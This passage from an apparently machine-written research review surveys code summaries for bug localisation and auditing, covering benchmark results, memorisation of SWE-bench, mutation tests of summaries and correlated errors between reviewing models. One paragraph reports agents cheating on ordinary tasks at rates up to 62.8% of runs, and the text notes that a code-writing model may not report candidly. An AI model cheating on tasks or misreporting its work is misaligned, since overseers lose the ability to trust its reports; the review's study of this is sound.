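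| Benchmark and search method | Paths | Role summaries | Technical summaries | Invented bug reports | Raw code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long Code Arena, BM25 | 0.453 | 0.573 | 0.613 | 0.233 | 0.627 |
| Long Code Arena, CodeXEmbed | 0.487 | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.413 | 0.587 |
| SWE-bench Verified, BM25 | 0.284 | 0.440 | 0.378 | 0.094 | 0.676 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GTE-Large | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.626 | 0.374 | 0.526 |
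| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3 | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.684 | 0.398 | 0.768 |

Raw code took up 10.4 times as many tokens as role summaries on Long Code Arena and 20.9 times as many on SWE-bench Verified. The role summaries beat raw code in four of the ten combinations of benchmark and search method and came within a percentage point of it in two others, which is a good result given their size. The technical summaries were about six times as long as the role summaries and did not consistently do better.

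Raw code clearly did best in some settings. With BM25 on SWE-bench Verified, it had a Hit@5 of 0.676, compared with 0.440 for role summaries. Bug reports for programming libraries often include function names and code fragments, which a word-matching search can find in the source but which summaries only partly keep. Paths did surprisingly well for their size, equalling role summaries with Qwen 3 on SWE-bench Verified. The invented bug reports did worst with every search method in this part of the study, even though they were meant to resemble real complaints.

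One bug in Astropy, a library for astronomers, shows how a summary can help. The faulty code, which converts positions in the sky into positions in an image, gave wrong results when a user selected a slice of the data. BM25 ranked the right file third when it searched role summaries, and missed it with the other four representations. The relevant words were also in the code, but they were scattered through a long file, while the summary had them in one paragraph.

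According to the same summary, the file allows slicing "while preserving correct coordinate transformations". This is wrong, because the bug was an incorrect transformation. The summariser seems to have described what the code was meant to do. The search still succeeded because it needed only the file's subject, but the summary would have falsely reassured someone reading it to look for unknown bugs.

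### Language models as searchers

Caumartin and colleagues next replaced the search methods with language models, using three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. These are the Hit@5 scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model size | Paths | Role summaries | Raw code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.392 | 0.318 | 0.360 |
| 14 billion parameters | 0.512 | 0.440 | 0.672 |
| 32 billion parameters | 0.668 | 0.736 | 0.721 |

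Only the largest model did better with summaries than with paths on this benchmark. On Long Code Arena, it scored 0.767 with summaries, 0.687 with paths and 0.753 with code. The 14-billion-parameter model again did worse with summaries than with paths, while the smallest model did best with code, followed by summaries and then paths. Caumartin and colleagues conclude that smaller models lack the understanding to match a summary reliably with a bug report.

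Different representations also found different bugs. On SWE-bench Verified, the largest model found a correct file for 447 of the 500 tasks with at least one representation, compared with 368 with role summaries alone. Merging its results from role summaries and raw code raised Hit@5 to 0.834. Merging summaries with paths achieved 0.802 and used about one twentieth as many tokens.

Summaries also helped when the team asked the largest model to reorder up to 20 files from an embedding search. On SWE-bench Verified with the Qwen 3 embeddings, role summaries raised Hit@5 from 0.626 to 0.788, but paths alone raised it to 0.780. Raw code made the results slightly worse. The team had limited each prompt to 16,000 tokens, and in more than four fifths of these tasks only one to five files of code would fit. A model that can read more at once would not have this limitation.

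Finally, the team added role summaries to Agentless, a program that finds and repairs bugs in fixed stages. Agentless already combined a language model's choice of paths with an embedding search of the code. On SWE-bench Verified, its Hit@6 rose from 0.898 to 0.918 with role summaries, and to 0.940 when the model also used them to reorder the results, a total gain of 21 bugs out of 500. This gain is useful but much smaller than Meta-RAG's lead over its rivals, probably because Agentless already had two good sources of information.

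### Results with late-2026 models

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder are old by the standards of late 2026. *CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) tested newer models on a system that uses short descriptions to decide which code to read. The main model first chooses files from an outline of the repository. It then receives descriptions of the functions and classes in those files, typically more than 300. Each description gives the name, the inputs and the connections to other code, usually with a summary of up to 400 characters. The model picks about seven starting points and, for each, chooses what to look at next, such as the functions that call it or the functions it calls. A program fetches that code, and the model reads it and ranks the places to edit.

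The main measure, Func@1, counts a result as correct only if the system's first answer is the only function or class that the developers edited. With GPT-6 Astra, CuraLoc achieved this on 304 of 454 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, or 67.0%. Another 119 tasks required edits in more than one place, so no single answer could be correct. CuraLoc got 91% of the other 335 tasks right. Its first ten files included every file it needed in 94.5% of all tasks.

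Summaries seem to account for only a small part of the success. RepoSearcher, in which the model alternates between reasoning and fetching code, got 303 tasks right by the same measure. A better model can also make up for a lot of missing guidance. Agentless rose from 39.6% with GPT-5.2 to 59.7% with GPT-6 Astra, a larger gain than any summary design produced in Caumartin and colleagues' comparisons on SWE-bench Verified with large language models.

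Warrier and colleagues also removed parts of CuraLoc to see what each contributed, using GPT-5.2 on 274 tasks from SWE-bench Lite:

| Version | Func@1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.2% |
| Without the prose summaries | 64.6% |
| Ranking made from descriptions, before reading any code | 55.8% |

Removing the summaries lowered the score by 2.6 percentage points, a net loss of seven tasks. Repeated runs of the full system varied by nearly as much, so the true effect could be close to zero. The system evidently chose what to read mostly from the names, inputs and connections. Reading the code and ranking again raised the score by 11.4 points over ranking from descriptions alone, which supports the idea that prose is more useful for finding functions to examine than for identifying the faulty one.

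Other results also support letting models explore the code. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026), a small model that explored the repository over many turns was more accurate than four published localisation systems running on the same model. But newer models still perform poorly when a report is harder to interpret or a fix is spread across many places. *MM-IssueLoc* (2026) tested them on reports that include images, and the best system at finding files, which used GPT-5.2, had a top-five score of only 38.96%. On a separate top-ten measure, its score fell from 83.10% on easy tasks to 2.84% on hard ones, which involve many edits. The task is harder still without a report. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), models received only a category of security weakness, and the best scored 0.229 out of 1 for naming the right files.

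### When the fix defines the right answer

All these benchmarks treat the code that developers changed as the correct answer. Warrier and colleagues point out that other correct fixes may change different code. A programmer could make the shop pay refunds on day 30 by changing `<` to `<=` in `refunds.py` or, less neatly, by changing the code that calls `refund_due` to pass an earlier date. If the developers chose the first fix, a search that returned only the file containing the calling code would score zero.

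*SWE-Bench+* (2024) gives an example from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, in which a model's fix changed `cbook.py` but the developers had changed `_axes.py`. The paper treats this as a failure to find the bug. Someone has to examine both fixes to tell such a failure from a sound alternative, because the localisation score can be the same for both.

The developers' change can also include files that have little to do with the fault, such as a new test, updated documentation or nearby code that was tidied. DNext's tickets involved an average of 7.2 files, so some of the files that the summary search missed may have been unimportant ones like these. If so, its Recall@10 of 0.49 understates the share of important files it found.

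Some of the reports are not about bugs. Asad and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 55,000 reports from five benchmarks, none from SWE-bench, and checked a sample by hand. On average, 34.82% of the reports in a benchmark were something else, such as requests for new features or tidier code. These can be easier to match with a file. For example, one report in another collection was about programmers misspelling "Transaction" as "Trasaction", and it listed the affected files. When the team removed the non-bug reports from the test set of one benchmark, MRR fell by between 4.68% and 21.74% for the six methods. The methods' ranking stayed the same, so this problem may affect comparisons between methods less than it affects their scores.

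Reports of real bugs can reveal too much as well. *SWE-Bench+* found SWE-bench tasks in which the report or the comments below it already outlined the solution. Finding a bug is much easier if the person reporting it has diagnosed it and named the function to change.

### Benchmarks that models may remember

The projects in SWE-bench are public and popular, so a model may have seen the code, the bug report and the fix during training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested this by asking models to name the faulty file from the text of a report, with no information about the repository's files. Their accuracy was up to 76% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% on repositories outside SWE-bench. Some of the correct answers will have been good guesses, since a report often mentions names that also appear in file paths, but the higher accuracy on SWE-bench Verified suggests that memory helped.

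In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested for memorization more directly. They revealed each SWE-bench Verified report to a model piece by piece and had experts check whether its answers included details it had not yet been shown. For every model tested, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of recall. The team then disguised the repositories by renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. The share of tasks the models solved fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

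The disguised repositories also made the models take more steps, and more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the code. Disguising tasks created after the models' release did not reduce the share solved, which makes it less likely that the disguise had simply made the tasks harder. Renaming caused the largest fall of any single change. A model that has memorised Django may identify a file from its path alone, so the good results for paths in the comparison by Caumartin and colleagues may partly reflect memorisation. They accept that memorisation may have inflated their scores, but expect the comparisons between representations to hold.

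A model can remember a fix and still fail to find the bug. *BenchChecker* (2026) examined 30 bugs that the leading systems consistently failed to fix even though the models had seen the solutions. In 16 cases, the systems failed because they could not locate the faulty code.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI later reported that the pass rate of leading models on the public part of SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Caumartin and colleagues and the CuraLoc team still used SWE-bench Verified for their 2026 experiments.

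Because DNext is private, GPT-4.1 is unlikely to have seen its code or bug tickets in training. The summaries' lead over Copilot and Cursor is therefore harder to attribute to memorization than any result on SWE-bench. But that lead was measured on only 87 tickets from a single Java system, and other researchers can't repeat the test without access to the code.

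## Why searching for a reported bug differs from auditing

A developer tracing a reported bug and an auditor looking for unknown ones are both short of time and must decide which code to open from brief descriptions of a large system. Bug localisation results are therefore relevant to auditing. The summary search on DNext shortlisted the right repository for most tickets, which showed that the summaries preserved each repository's purpose. An auditor who has decided to check how a system handles refunds could expect similar summaries to lead to the refund code.

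Agents do much worse when they have to find a bug themselves than when they are given a detailed description of it. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 tasks built from real bug fixes in 200 open-source web applications. The agents could read all the code and use the running application in a browser. When five agents received a detailed description of the bug, each passed about 96% of the tasks. When they were asked only to find and fix problems in a named area of the product, the same five passed between 35.0% and 51.5%.

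Yao and colleagues also traced where agents got stuck. On average, agents reached the feature containing the bug in 75.4% of runs but identified the faulty behaviour in only 50.0%. One bug was in Focalboard, a project-planning tool. When a user shared a board with a colleague, the board never appeared in the colleague's sidebar. All four agents that the team examined on this task reached the empty sidebar, and two fixed the bug. GPT-6 Astra moved on without comment, and Claude Opus 5 decided that the behaviour was intended because the existing tests expected no change to the sidebar. With a bug report, both would have known that the board should be there.

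Auditing a whole repository is harder still. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 repositories from the start of 2025 and collected the 2,457 bugs in them that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents told to audit a whole repository reported only a handful of problems each and found under 1% of those bugs. The team then split each repository into small groups of files and gave each group's full code to a separate agent session. The best configuration found 20.8%. The improvement came from giving the agents all the code to read, which layered summaries are meant to avoid.

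### What a bug report contributes

Once a bug report has supplied the symptom, a search needs little information about the code. The largest model tested by Caumartin and colleagues scored about nine tenths as well with file paths alone as with summaries, even though a path such as `payments/refunds.py` describes no behaviour. Some of that score may come from the model having memorised well-known projects. Even so, a summary can do well on these benchmarks even if it contains little about how the code behaves.

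The five invented bug reports per file are the closest thing in that study to a description written for auditors, and they performed worst. With the largest model, their Hit@5 was 26% lower than that of paths on one benchmark and 32% lower on the other. Yet some of the reports described real bugs. In one sample file, creating any `User` creates another, and so on until the program crashes, and the invented reports for that file describe exactly this fault. An auditor would probably find them more useful than an account of what the class is for, but a benchmark that scores only whether the search found the right file gives no credit for describing a real bug.

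The DNext search that led to a missing check began with a ticket whose writer had already noticed that the system accepted orders for services that weren't in the catalogue. This search looks more like an audit, since the summaries couldn't describe code that didn't exist. In another ticket, someone reported that an account's revision number stayed at zero when an external reference was added but went up when the name was changed. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues report that the summary search found the validator responsible. The person who wrote that ticket had noticed that two similar actions gave different results, and that comparison exposes the fault. An auditor who reads that a file "validates changes to accounts" has no such comparison to start from.

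### When most of the code is sound

All 87 DNext tickets described a real bug, as do most tasks in localisation benchmarks. A search program that returns ten files every time is therefore never penalised for flagging a system that has no bugs. An auditor can err by missing a defect or by reporting one that doesn't exist.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured how often an auditing model missed defects and how often it flagged correct code. One company's model wrote short Python functions, and another company's model reviewed each function eight times alongside its specification. Dong counted a function as flagged if any review reported a serious problem. The auditor flagged 30.0% of the 110 defective functions and 16.0% of the 150 correct ones. The defective functions were hard cases, because all of them had passed the tests visible to the model that wrote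 them.

How useful such flags are depends on how common defects are. If p is the share of functions that are defective, r the share of defective functions flagged and f the share of sound functions flagged, then

share of flags that are real = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

This worked example uses Dong's values of r and f and an invented system size of 10,000 functions.

| Functions that are defective | Defective functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Flags that are real |
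|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (as in Dong's sample) | 1,260 | 928 | 58% |
| 10% | 300 | 1,440 | 17% |
| 1% | 30 | 1,584 | 1.9% |

In the last row, the auditor has to examine about 54 flagged functions for every defect found. At ten minutes each, the 1,614 flags would take 269 hours, and 70 of the 100 defects would still be unflagged. An auditor choosing functions at random would have to examine 100 for every defect, so the flags less than double the yield. Dong's auditor also had access to the code. A reader of summaries would probably do worse on details such as the `<` in `refund_due`.

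False alarms need not be this common. *PROBE* used a panel of models to judge whether the agents' findings were real bugs, and told each judge to demonstrate the bug on a realistic input. The panel accepted 85% of the findings, and a human grader mostly agreed. Large repositories contain many bugs, and agents that can run the code can check their suspicions. But the configuration with the best recall reported 8,285 problems, more than 400 per repository. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would remain unfixed for at least a decade. An auditor with such a list would have fewer false alarms to dismiss, but would need more time to decide which real bugs matter.

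An auditor also has a harder time knowing when to stop. A developer can stop once the reported bug is found, but an auditor who finds one defect has learned little about how many remain. In Dong's experiment, the eighth reading still raised the share of defects found by 1.93 percentage points. Even when a new run finds nothing new, the auditor can't safely stop, because repeated runs tend to find the same things. Within the same type of bug, runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. Wrong comparisons and arithmetic made up 19% of agents' findings but only 10% of maintainers' fixes. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a supported kind of input, made up 8% of agents' findings and 18% of maintainers' fixes. An auditor could run the same model until it stopped finding new bugs and still miss many cases of incomplete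 input handling.

### A different reader

In the DNext experiment, GPT-4.1 read about 75,000 tokens per ticket. That is roughly 56,000 words, which would take a person nearly four hours at 240 words a minute. A developer would skim, or stop at the first plausible file, so the search's success rate is a poor guide to how well a person would do with the same summaries. Even among the models that Caumartin and colleagues tested, the benefit of summaries depended on the model. But people have some advantages, such as when someone who works for the shop already knows about the promise to customers and doesn't have to look it up.

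### When the author also writes the summary

People wrote most of the code in these localisation benchmarks, and a model that had no part in writing it produced the summaries. In an AI-written codebase, the same model may write both the code and the summaries, so one mistake can produce both a defect and a description that hides it. Suppose the model misreads the shop's terms as requiring customers to return goods in fewer than 30 days. It writes `<`, and later describes the function as "refunds returns made within the policy period", because the code matches its reading of the policy.

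*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only check the code against itself. If an author and a reviewer each overlook 30% of possible mistakes, 9% get past both when their oversights are independent, and 30% when they overlook the same mistakes.

Using a different model as the summariser should help, but by how much depends on how alike the models' mistakes are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of this called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

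CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question, right or wrong, taking into account the probability each model gives each option. The other term, c_exp, is how often they would agree if they had the same accuracy but their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on about 1%, so c_exp is about 0.65. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

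Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble capable judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

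The team also compared 130 models and found that mistakes by models from different developers became more alike as the models became more capable. If that continues, using one company's model to describe code written by another's will provide less protection than it seems to. But the models tested were older and were answering multiple-choice questions, not summarising code.

Two later papers suggest that the problem persists in newer models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. They estimated how similar two models are from how much space is saved by compressing their answers together, after adjusting for the mix of characters each model uses. On a scale where zero is chance, shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar,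 which is about half as much but still above chance. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 models in a frontier pool got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong, far more than the average correlation between pairs would predict.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other model, which may simply have been the better reviewer.

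*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers that could rewrite solutions to programming problems, and ability clearly mattered. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's solutions from 71.6% to 89.7%, while review by GPT-5.5 lowered the pass rate of Claude's from 91.4% to 82.8%. GPT-5.5 also raised the pass rate of its own solutions to 84.5%, so a model can catch some of its own mistakes when it looks for them, which a summariser usually isn't instructed to do.

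The model that wrote the code may also not report candidly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026 found that agents' rates of cheating on ordinary tasks ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

### Turning an audit into questions

Defenders of summaries can reply that an audit can also start with a topic. The auditor can prepare questions such as "Where is access checked?" or "Where are passwords stored?" and search the summaries for each one. Each question then serves partly as a bug report, because it leads the auditor to code with a recognisable purpose, which they can read.

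This approach suits defects that people can name in advance, such as a missing access check or a badly stored password. Asking directly also reveals some flaws that a model missed when it wrote the code. *Broken by Default* (2026) asked models to review 89 of their own programs for security problems, all of which a mathematical checking tool had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, so they evidently knew about many of these weaknesses but had not applied that knowledge when writing. However, they were reading the code itself, and a summary might have left the weakness out.

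Written requirements are another good source of questions. From the shop's terms, an auditor could ask "Does a return on day 30 get a full refund?" and trace the answer through `refunds.py` to the faulty comparison. Asking about each kind of input the system should accept might also uncover some of the missing branches that agents reported relatively rarely in *PROBE*.

But questions about safety often require a complete answer. A developer can start fixing a reported bug with one correct file, while an auditor who wants to know whether access is always checked must examine every route to the data. The DNext search missed about half of the files that developers changed. Suppose the shop's code has five ways to display a customer's order and one lacks an access check. A search for access checks will tend to return the other four, because their summaries mention checks. The auditor would do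 better to ask for every function that displays an order and open each one.

A more specific instruction can also produce more false alarms. Dong added one sentence telling the auditor to find what the visible tests did not cover. The auditor then flagged a larger share of the defective functions (up 30.9 percentage points), but also a larger share of the correct ones (up 20.7 points).

Some defects escape because the auditor asks a slightly wrong question. "Can a colleague open a shared board?" would not have exposed the Focalboard bug, since the colleague could still open the board through a direct link. The fault appeared only to someone who shared a board, logged in as the colleague and looked at the sidebar. Other defects escape because nobody has decided what the code should do. Dong had auditors from three model families read 110 defective functions repeatedly, and they never flagged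 57 of them. Two model raters judged that in 44 of those 57, the specification did not settle the result that the hidden tests expected. A question taken from the specification would not have exposed those 44 defects.

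## Changing the code to see whether the summary changes

If a working program and a defective one get the same description, nobody can tell from the description which is which. Khatib, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, measured how often this happens. They had a model describe a working program, made one small change to what the program does, and had the model describe it again. People then compared the two descriptions to see whether they revealed the change. Software testers call this kind of deliberate change a mutation and use it as a stand-in for a bug.

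### The mutation test

The team made three kinds of mutation by hand. Each could happen to the online shop's refund function:

| Kind of mutation | What changes | Example in `refund_due` |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A line disappears, moves or appears twice | Delete `return order.price_paid` |
| Value | A number or other fixed value | Change `30` to `31` |
| Decision | An arithmetic or logical operator | Change `<=` to `<` |

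The model received the code and the instruction "Explain the following code snippet in plain English." Each request used a new session, so the model never saw its earlier description. A mutation counted as detected if a person could identify it by comparing the two descriptions. The team considered automating this by rebuilding the code from each description and running tests on it, but worried that rebuilding errors would hide such small changes.

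The first part of the experiment used 12 Python programs that GPT-4 had written and the team had edited. They ranged from single functions to programs with several classes and several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The team made 27 mutations to each program, spread over its beginning, middle and end, for a total of 324. Two of the researchers independently judged every pair of descriptions and agreed on 96.6% of them.

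| Type of program | Mutations that GPT-4's descriptions revealed |
|---|---|
| Single function | 76.5% |
| One class | 33.3% |
| Several classes | 28.4% |
| Several classes with threads | 17.3% |

The mutations that the descriptions missed also tended to be in longer programs, with a median length of 116 lines, compared with 60 for the mutations they revealed. Longer programs tend to be more complex, so it is hard to tell whether length or complexity did more harm. The position of the mutation made no significant difference, and neither did its kind when the team pooled all the programs. Among the one-class programs, however, the descriptions revealed 48% of value mutations but only 19% of decision mutations, the kind that resembles the refund defect.

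The second part used 50 programs from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection that experienced programmers wrote to be harder than the usual benchmarks and to avoid overlap with models' training data. Each program received one mutation of each of the three kinds. GPT-4's descriptions revealed 74 of the 150 mutations, or 49.3%. Most of these programs are single functions, so this result should be compared with the 76.5% in the first row of the table. The rate may be lower because GPT-4's own code was easier for it to describe, or because the human-written problems were harder.

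### Misstatements and omissions

One of the mutated programs contained a heap, a list arranged so that its smallest item always comes first. The function `get_min` should return that item:

```python
def get_min(self):
    if not self.heap:
        return None
    return self.heap[-1]   # before the mutation: self.heap[0]
```

In Python, position 0 is the first item in a list and position -1 is the last, so the mutated function returns the last item, which is usually not the smallest. GPT-4 described both versions as returning the smallest element in the heap. That description is wrong for the mutated version, and an auditor who trusted it would have no reason to open the function.

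Another program used Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to connect a set of points. It sorts the points into groups, and each group has one representative, called its root. The function `find` looks up the root of a point's group:

```python
def find(parent, i):
    if parent[i] == i:
        return             # before the mutation: return i
    return find(parent, parent[i])
```

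The mutated function reaches the root but returns nothing, so the rest of the program, which needs the answer, fails. In both descriptions, GPT-4 wrote that the function finds the root, which is still true in a narrow sense, but left out what it returns. Most readers would assume that a function that finds something also returns it, so this omission can mislead them as badly as a false statement.

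Khatib and colleagues found both kinds of failure in both sets of programs but did not count them. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, counted them in specifications, which are detailed plain-language lists of what a program must do. A model wrote questions about each program's behaviour and took the answers from the code. It then tried to answer the same questions from the specification alone. The main test used 911 questions about 15 programs from a credit-card application. The answers from the specifications conflicted with those from the code on 120 questions (13%), and the specifications lacked the information to answer another 256 (28%), so omissions were about twice as common as misstatements.

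The true number of omissions may be higher. The model that compared the answers could count a general statement that the program checks a limit as a match for the exact limit, even though the exact limit is what matters in `refund_due`. The model also made outright mistakes. An expert checked 120 of its verdicts on these specifications and considered 93 correct.

Such questions can also improve a description. Erata and colleagues had a model revise the specifications seven times, each time using the failures on a fresh set of questions. On the original 911 questions, which the revising model never saw, conflicts fell from 120 to 46 and gaps from 256 to 59. This brought agreement to 88.5% of answers, compared with 81.7% when a model revised the specifications by rereading the code without any questions. But an expert checked 30 of the edits and found that five introduced false claims.

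Writing less can prevent misstatements, but it tends to cause omissions. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), which tests how well AI assistants answer programmers' questions about code, found false information in 58.3% of answers on average. Apart from Grok 4, the models that made the fewest false statements had lower overall scores, mostly because they left things out.

### What GPT-5.2 noticed

Khatib and colleagues repeated the second part of their experiment with GPT-5.2, using the same 150 mutations and the same instruction. This model is about two years newer than the version of GPT-4 they had tested, which dates from November 2023. (*PieArena* (2026), a comparison of models at negotiation, lists a GPT-5.2 version from December 2025.)

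| Kind of mutation | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46% | 76% |
| Value | 58% | 92% |
| Decision | 44% | 88% |
| All | 49.3% | 85.3% |

This improvement is large, and was greatest for decision mutations. GPT-5.2's descriptions still failed to reveal 22 of the 150 changes, including 12 statement mutations.

In more than 48% of the cases where GPT-5.2's descriptions revealed the mutation, they also included words that marked it as an error, such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash". That is about 62 of the 150 mutations, or 41%. In many of the other detected cases, the model described the changed behaviour as if the programmer had intended it.

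This matters because an auditor has only one description, whereas the judges saw descriptions of both the correct and the mutated program and knew that exactly one thing had changed. Suppose a description of `refund_due` contains the words "fewer than 30 days". The change is obvious next to an earlier description that reads "30 days or fewer", but without that comparison, only someone who knows what the shop promised would see that the phrase is wrong. An auditor with GPT-5.2's descriptions might therefore notice as few as 41% of these mutations if they rely on the explicit warnings, or up to 85% if they know exactly how every function should behave.

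The 41% probably overstates how often a model would warn about defects in business software. The test programs mostly solve standard programming problems, and a mutation often breaks a well-known method in a way that a model can recognise. In contrast, `days < 30` looks normal to a summariser that hasn't been given the shop's terms. The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-5.2 found fault with the original, correct programs, so many of the warnings could be false alarms when most of the code is correct.

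No one seems to have published the same test on a model newer than GPT-5.2. Given such a large gain in two years, current models would probably miss even fewer mutations in programs this small.

### Names and familiar patterns

Many of GPT-4's misstatements described what a program of that type normally does. Merge sort, a standard way of putting a list in order, keeps a counter that advances each time the program copies an item. The team deleted one of the lines that advance a counter, and GPT-4 still described the counter as advancing. In another program, a function printed each customer's wallet balance after the label "Wallet:". The team changed it to print the contents of the customer's shopping cart but kept the label, and GPT-4 still described it as listing wallet balances. Khatib and colleagues conclude that the model relied heavily on names and typical patterns.

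*Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2024) had earlier found a similar reliance on names. Haldar and Hockenmaier gave models altered versions of Python functions and scored the resulting summaries with BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a summary shares with a description written by a person. The maximum score is 100.

| What the model saw | CodeT5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) |
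|---|---|---|---|
| The original function | 17.7 | 19.2 | 22.4 |
| The function with a scrambled name | 11.6 | 18.7 | 21.3 |
| The function with another function's name | 11.3 | 15.7 | 21.2 |
| Only the first line, with the name and inputs | 13.9 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

Llama 2 kept about four fifths of its BLEU score when every working line was removed from the code it was given. CodeT5, a much smaller model, scored higher when given a correct function name and no code than when given all the code and a wrong name. This is partly because programmers' own descriptions often repeat words from the function's name, so a summary can score well by doing the same. Like the volunteers' ratings of file summaries, BLEU scores can be high even when a summary contains nothing about how the function works.

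Newer models also write much worse summaries when the names are removed. *When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names in a set of Python classes with uninformative ones and had GPT-4o grade the summaries, including its own, out of 100. The score for GPT-4o's summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and the score for those of DeepSeek V3, the least affected of the four models, fell from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but after they were replaced it described the updates to a grid line by line and never identified the game. Scores for summaries of solutions to programming-contest problems fell by less than six points for every model, probably because the names in such code are short and uninformative to begin with.

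A summariser that needs names to identify a program's purpose may still describe its behaviour correctly. The grading rewarded summaries that captured the purpose, but an auditor might learn more from a line-by-line account. Wrong names are a more serious problem for an audit because they can lead to false descriptions.

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested the effects of missing and misleading names separately. They gave a model a function and two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to an unrelated function, and asked it to choose. GPT-4o-mini was right 99.0% of the time, both with the original names and with placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`. When the names came from the unrelated function, its accuracy fell to 76.1%. GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 92.8% to 52.4%, little better than the 50% expected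 from guessing.

In a separate test, the team changed one name at a time and scored the summaries. Changing the function's name lowered the scores more than changing the name of an input or a variable, although a function's name appears only about once in its own code. Warning the models that names might be unreliable, and showing them examples, recovered part of the loss but never all of it.

Names mattered much less when the task was narrower. Shen and colleagues asked three models what type of data a particular variable held, such as a number or a list, when the nearby code was enough to determine it. Replacing the original names with misleading ones changed accuracy by less than three percentage points, and sometimes raised it. A specific question may make a model check the code when a request for a summary would not. If so, an auditor who wants to know about day 30 would do better to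 ask a model to answer that question from the code than to rely on a general summary to mention it.

*Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found that hiding names in the code reduced the share of standard algorithms that models recognised by 4 to 5 percentage points, but increased the share of their identifications that were correct. One possible reason for the increase is that the models could no longer be misled by a function with "sort" in its name that did something else.

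The models in most of these studies are old, and recent ones may be harder to mislead. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 overrode wrong names in every test on readable code, but there were only a few such tests. Misleading names can also affect people. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), 50 computer science students predicted the output of short functions. Misleading names lowered the beginners' accuracy from 34% to 26%, while the most experienced students did no worse.

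Misleading names in audited code are usually chosen in good faith. A programmer or AI agent calls a function `get_min` because it is supposed to return the minimum. If the code contains a mistake, the name still describes the intended behaviour, and a summariser that relies on the name will report that behaviour instead of what the code does.

### When losing the bug is useful

The same tendency can help to repair code. In *Code Summaries as Diagnostic Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, Twist and Zhang (2026) had a model summarise a faulty function and then write a new function from the summary. Suppose the summariser describes `refund_due` as "refunds purchases returned within 30 days". A model that writes new code from this sentence may well fix the bug by using `<=`, but an auditor who reads it will probably approve the faulty function.

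The experiment used eight models and 164 Python functions, each with a bug that someone had inserted by hand. The models did not see the original task or the tests. For comparison, the team also asked each model to repair the faulty code directly. These are averages over the eight models:

| Method | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| Direct repair, without a summary | 52.4% |
| Neutral summary | 37.9% |
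| One-sentence summary | 33.9% |
| Summary of the expected behaviour | 38.3% |
| Summary after a warning that the code might have bugs | 43.8% |
| Summary after being told that the code has a bug | 57.4% |

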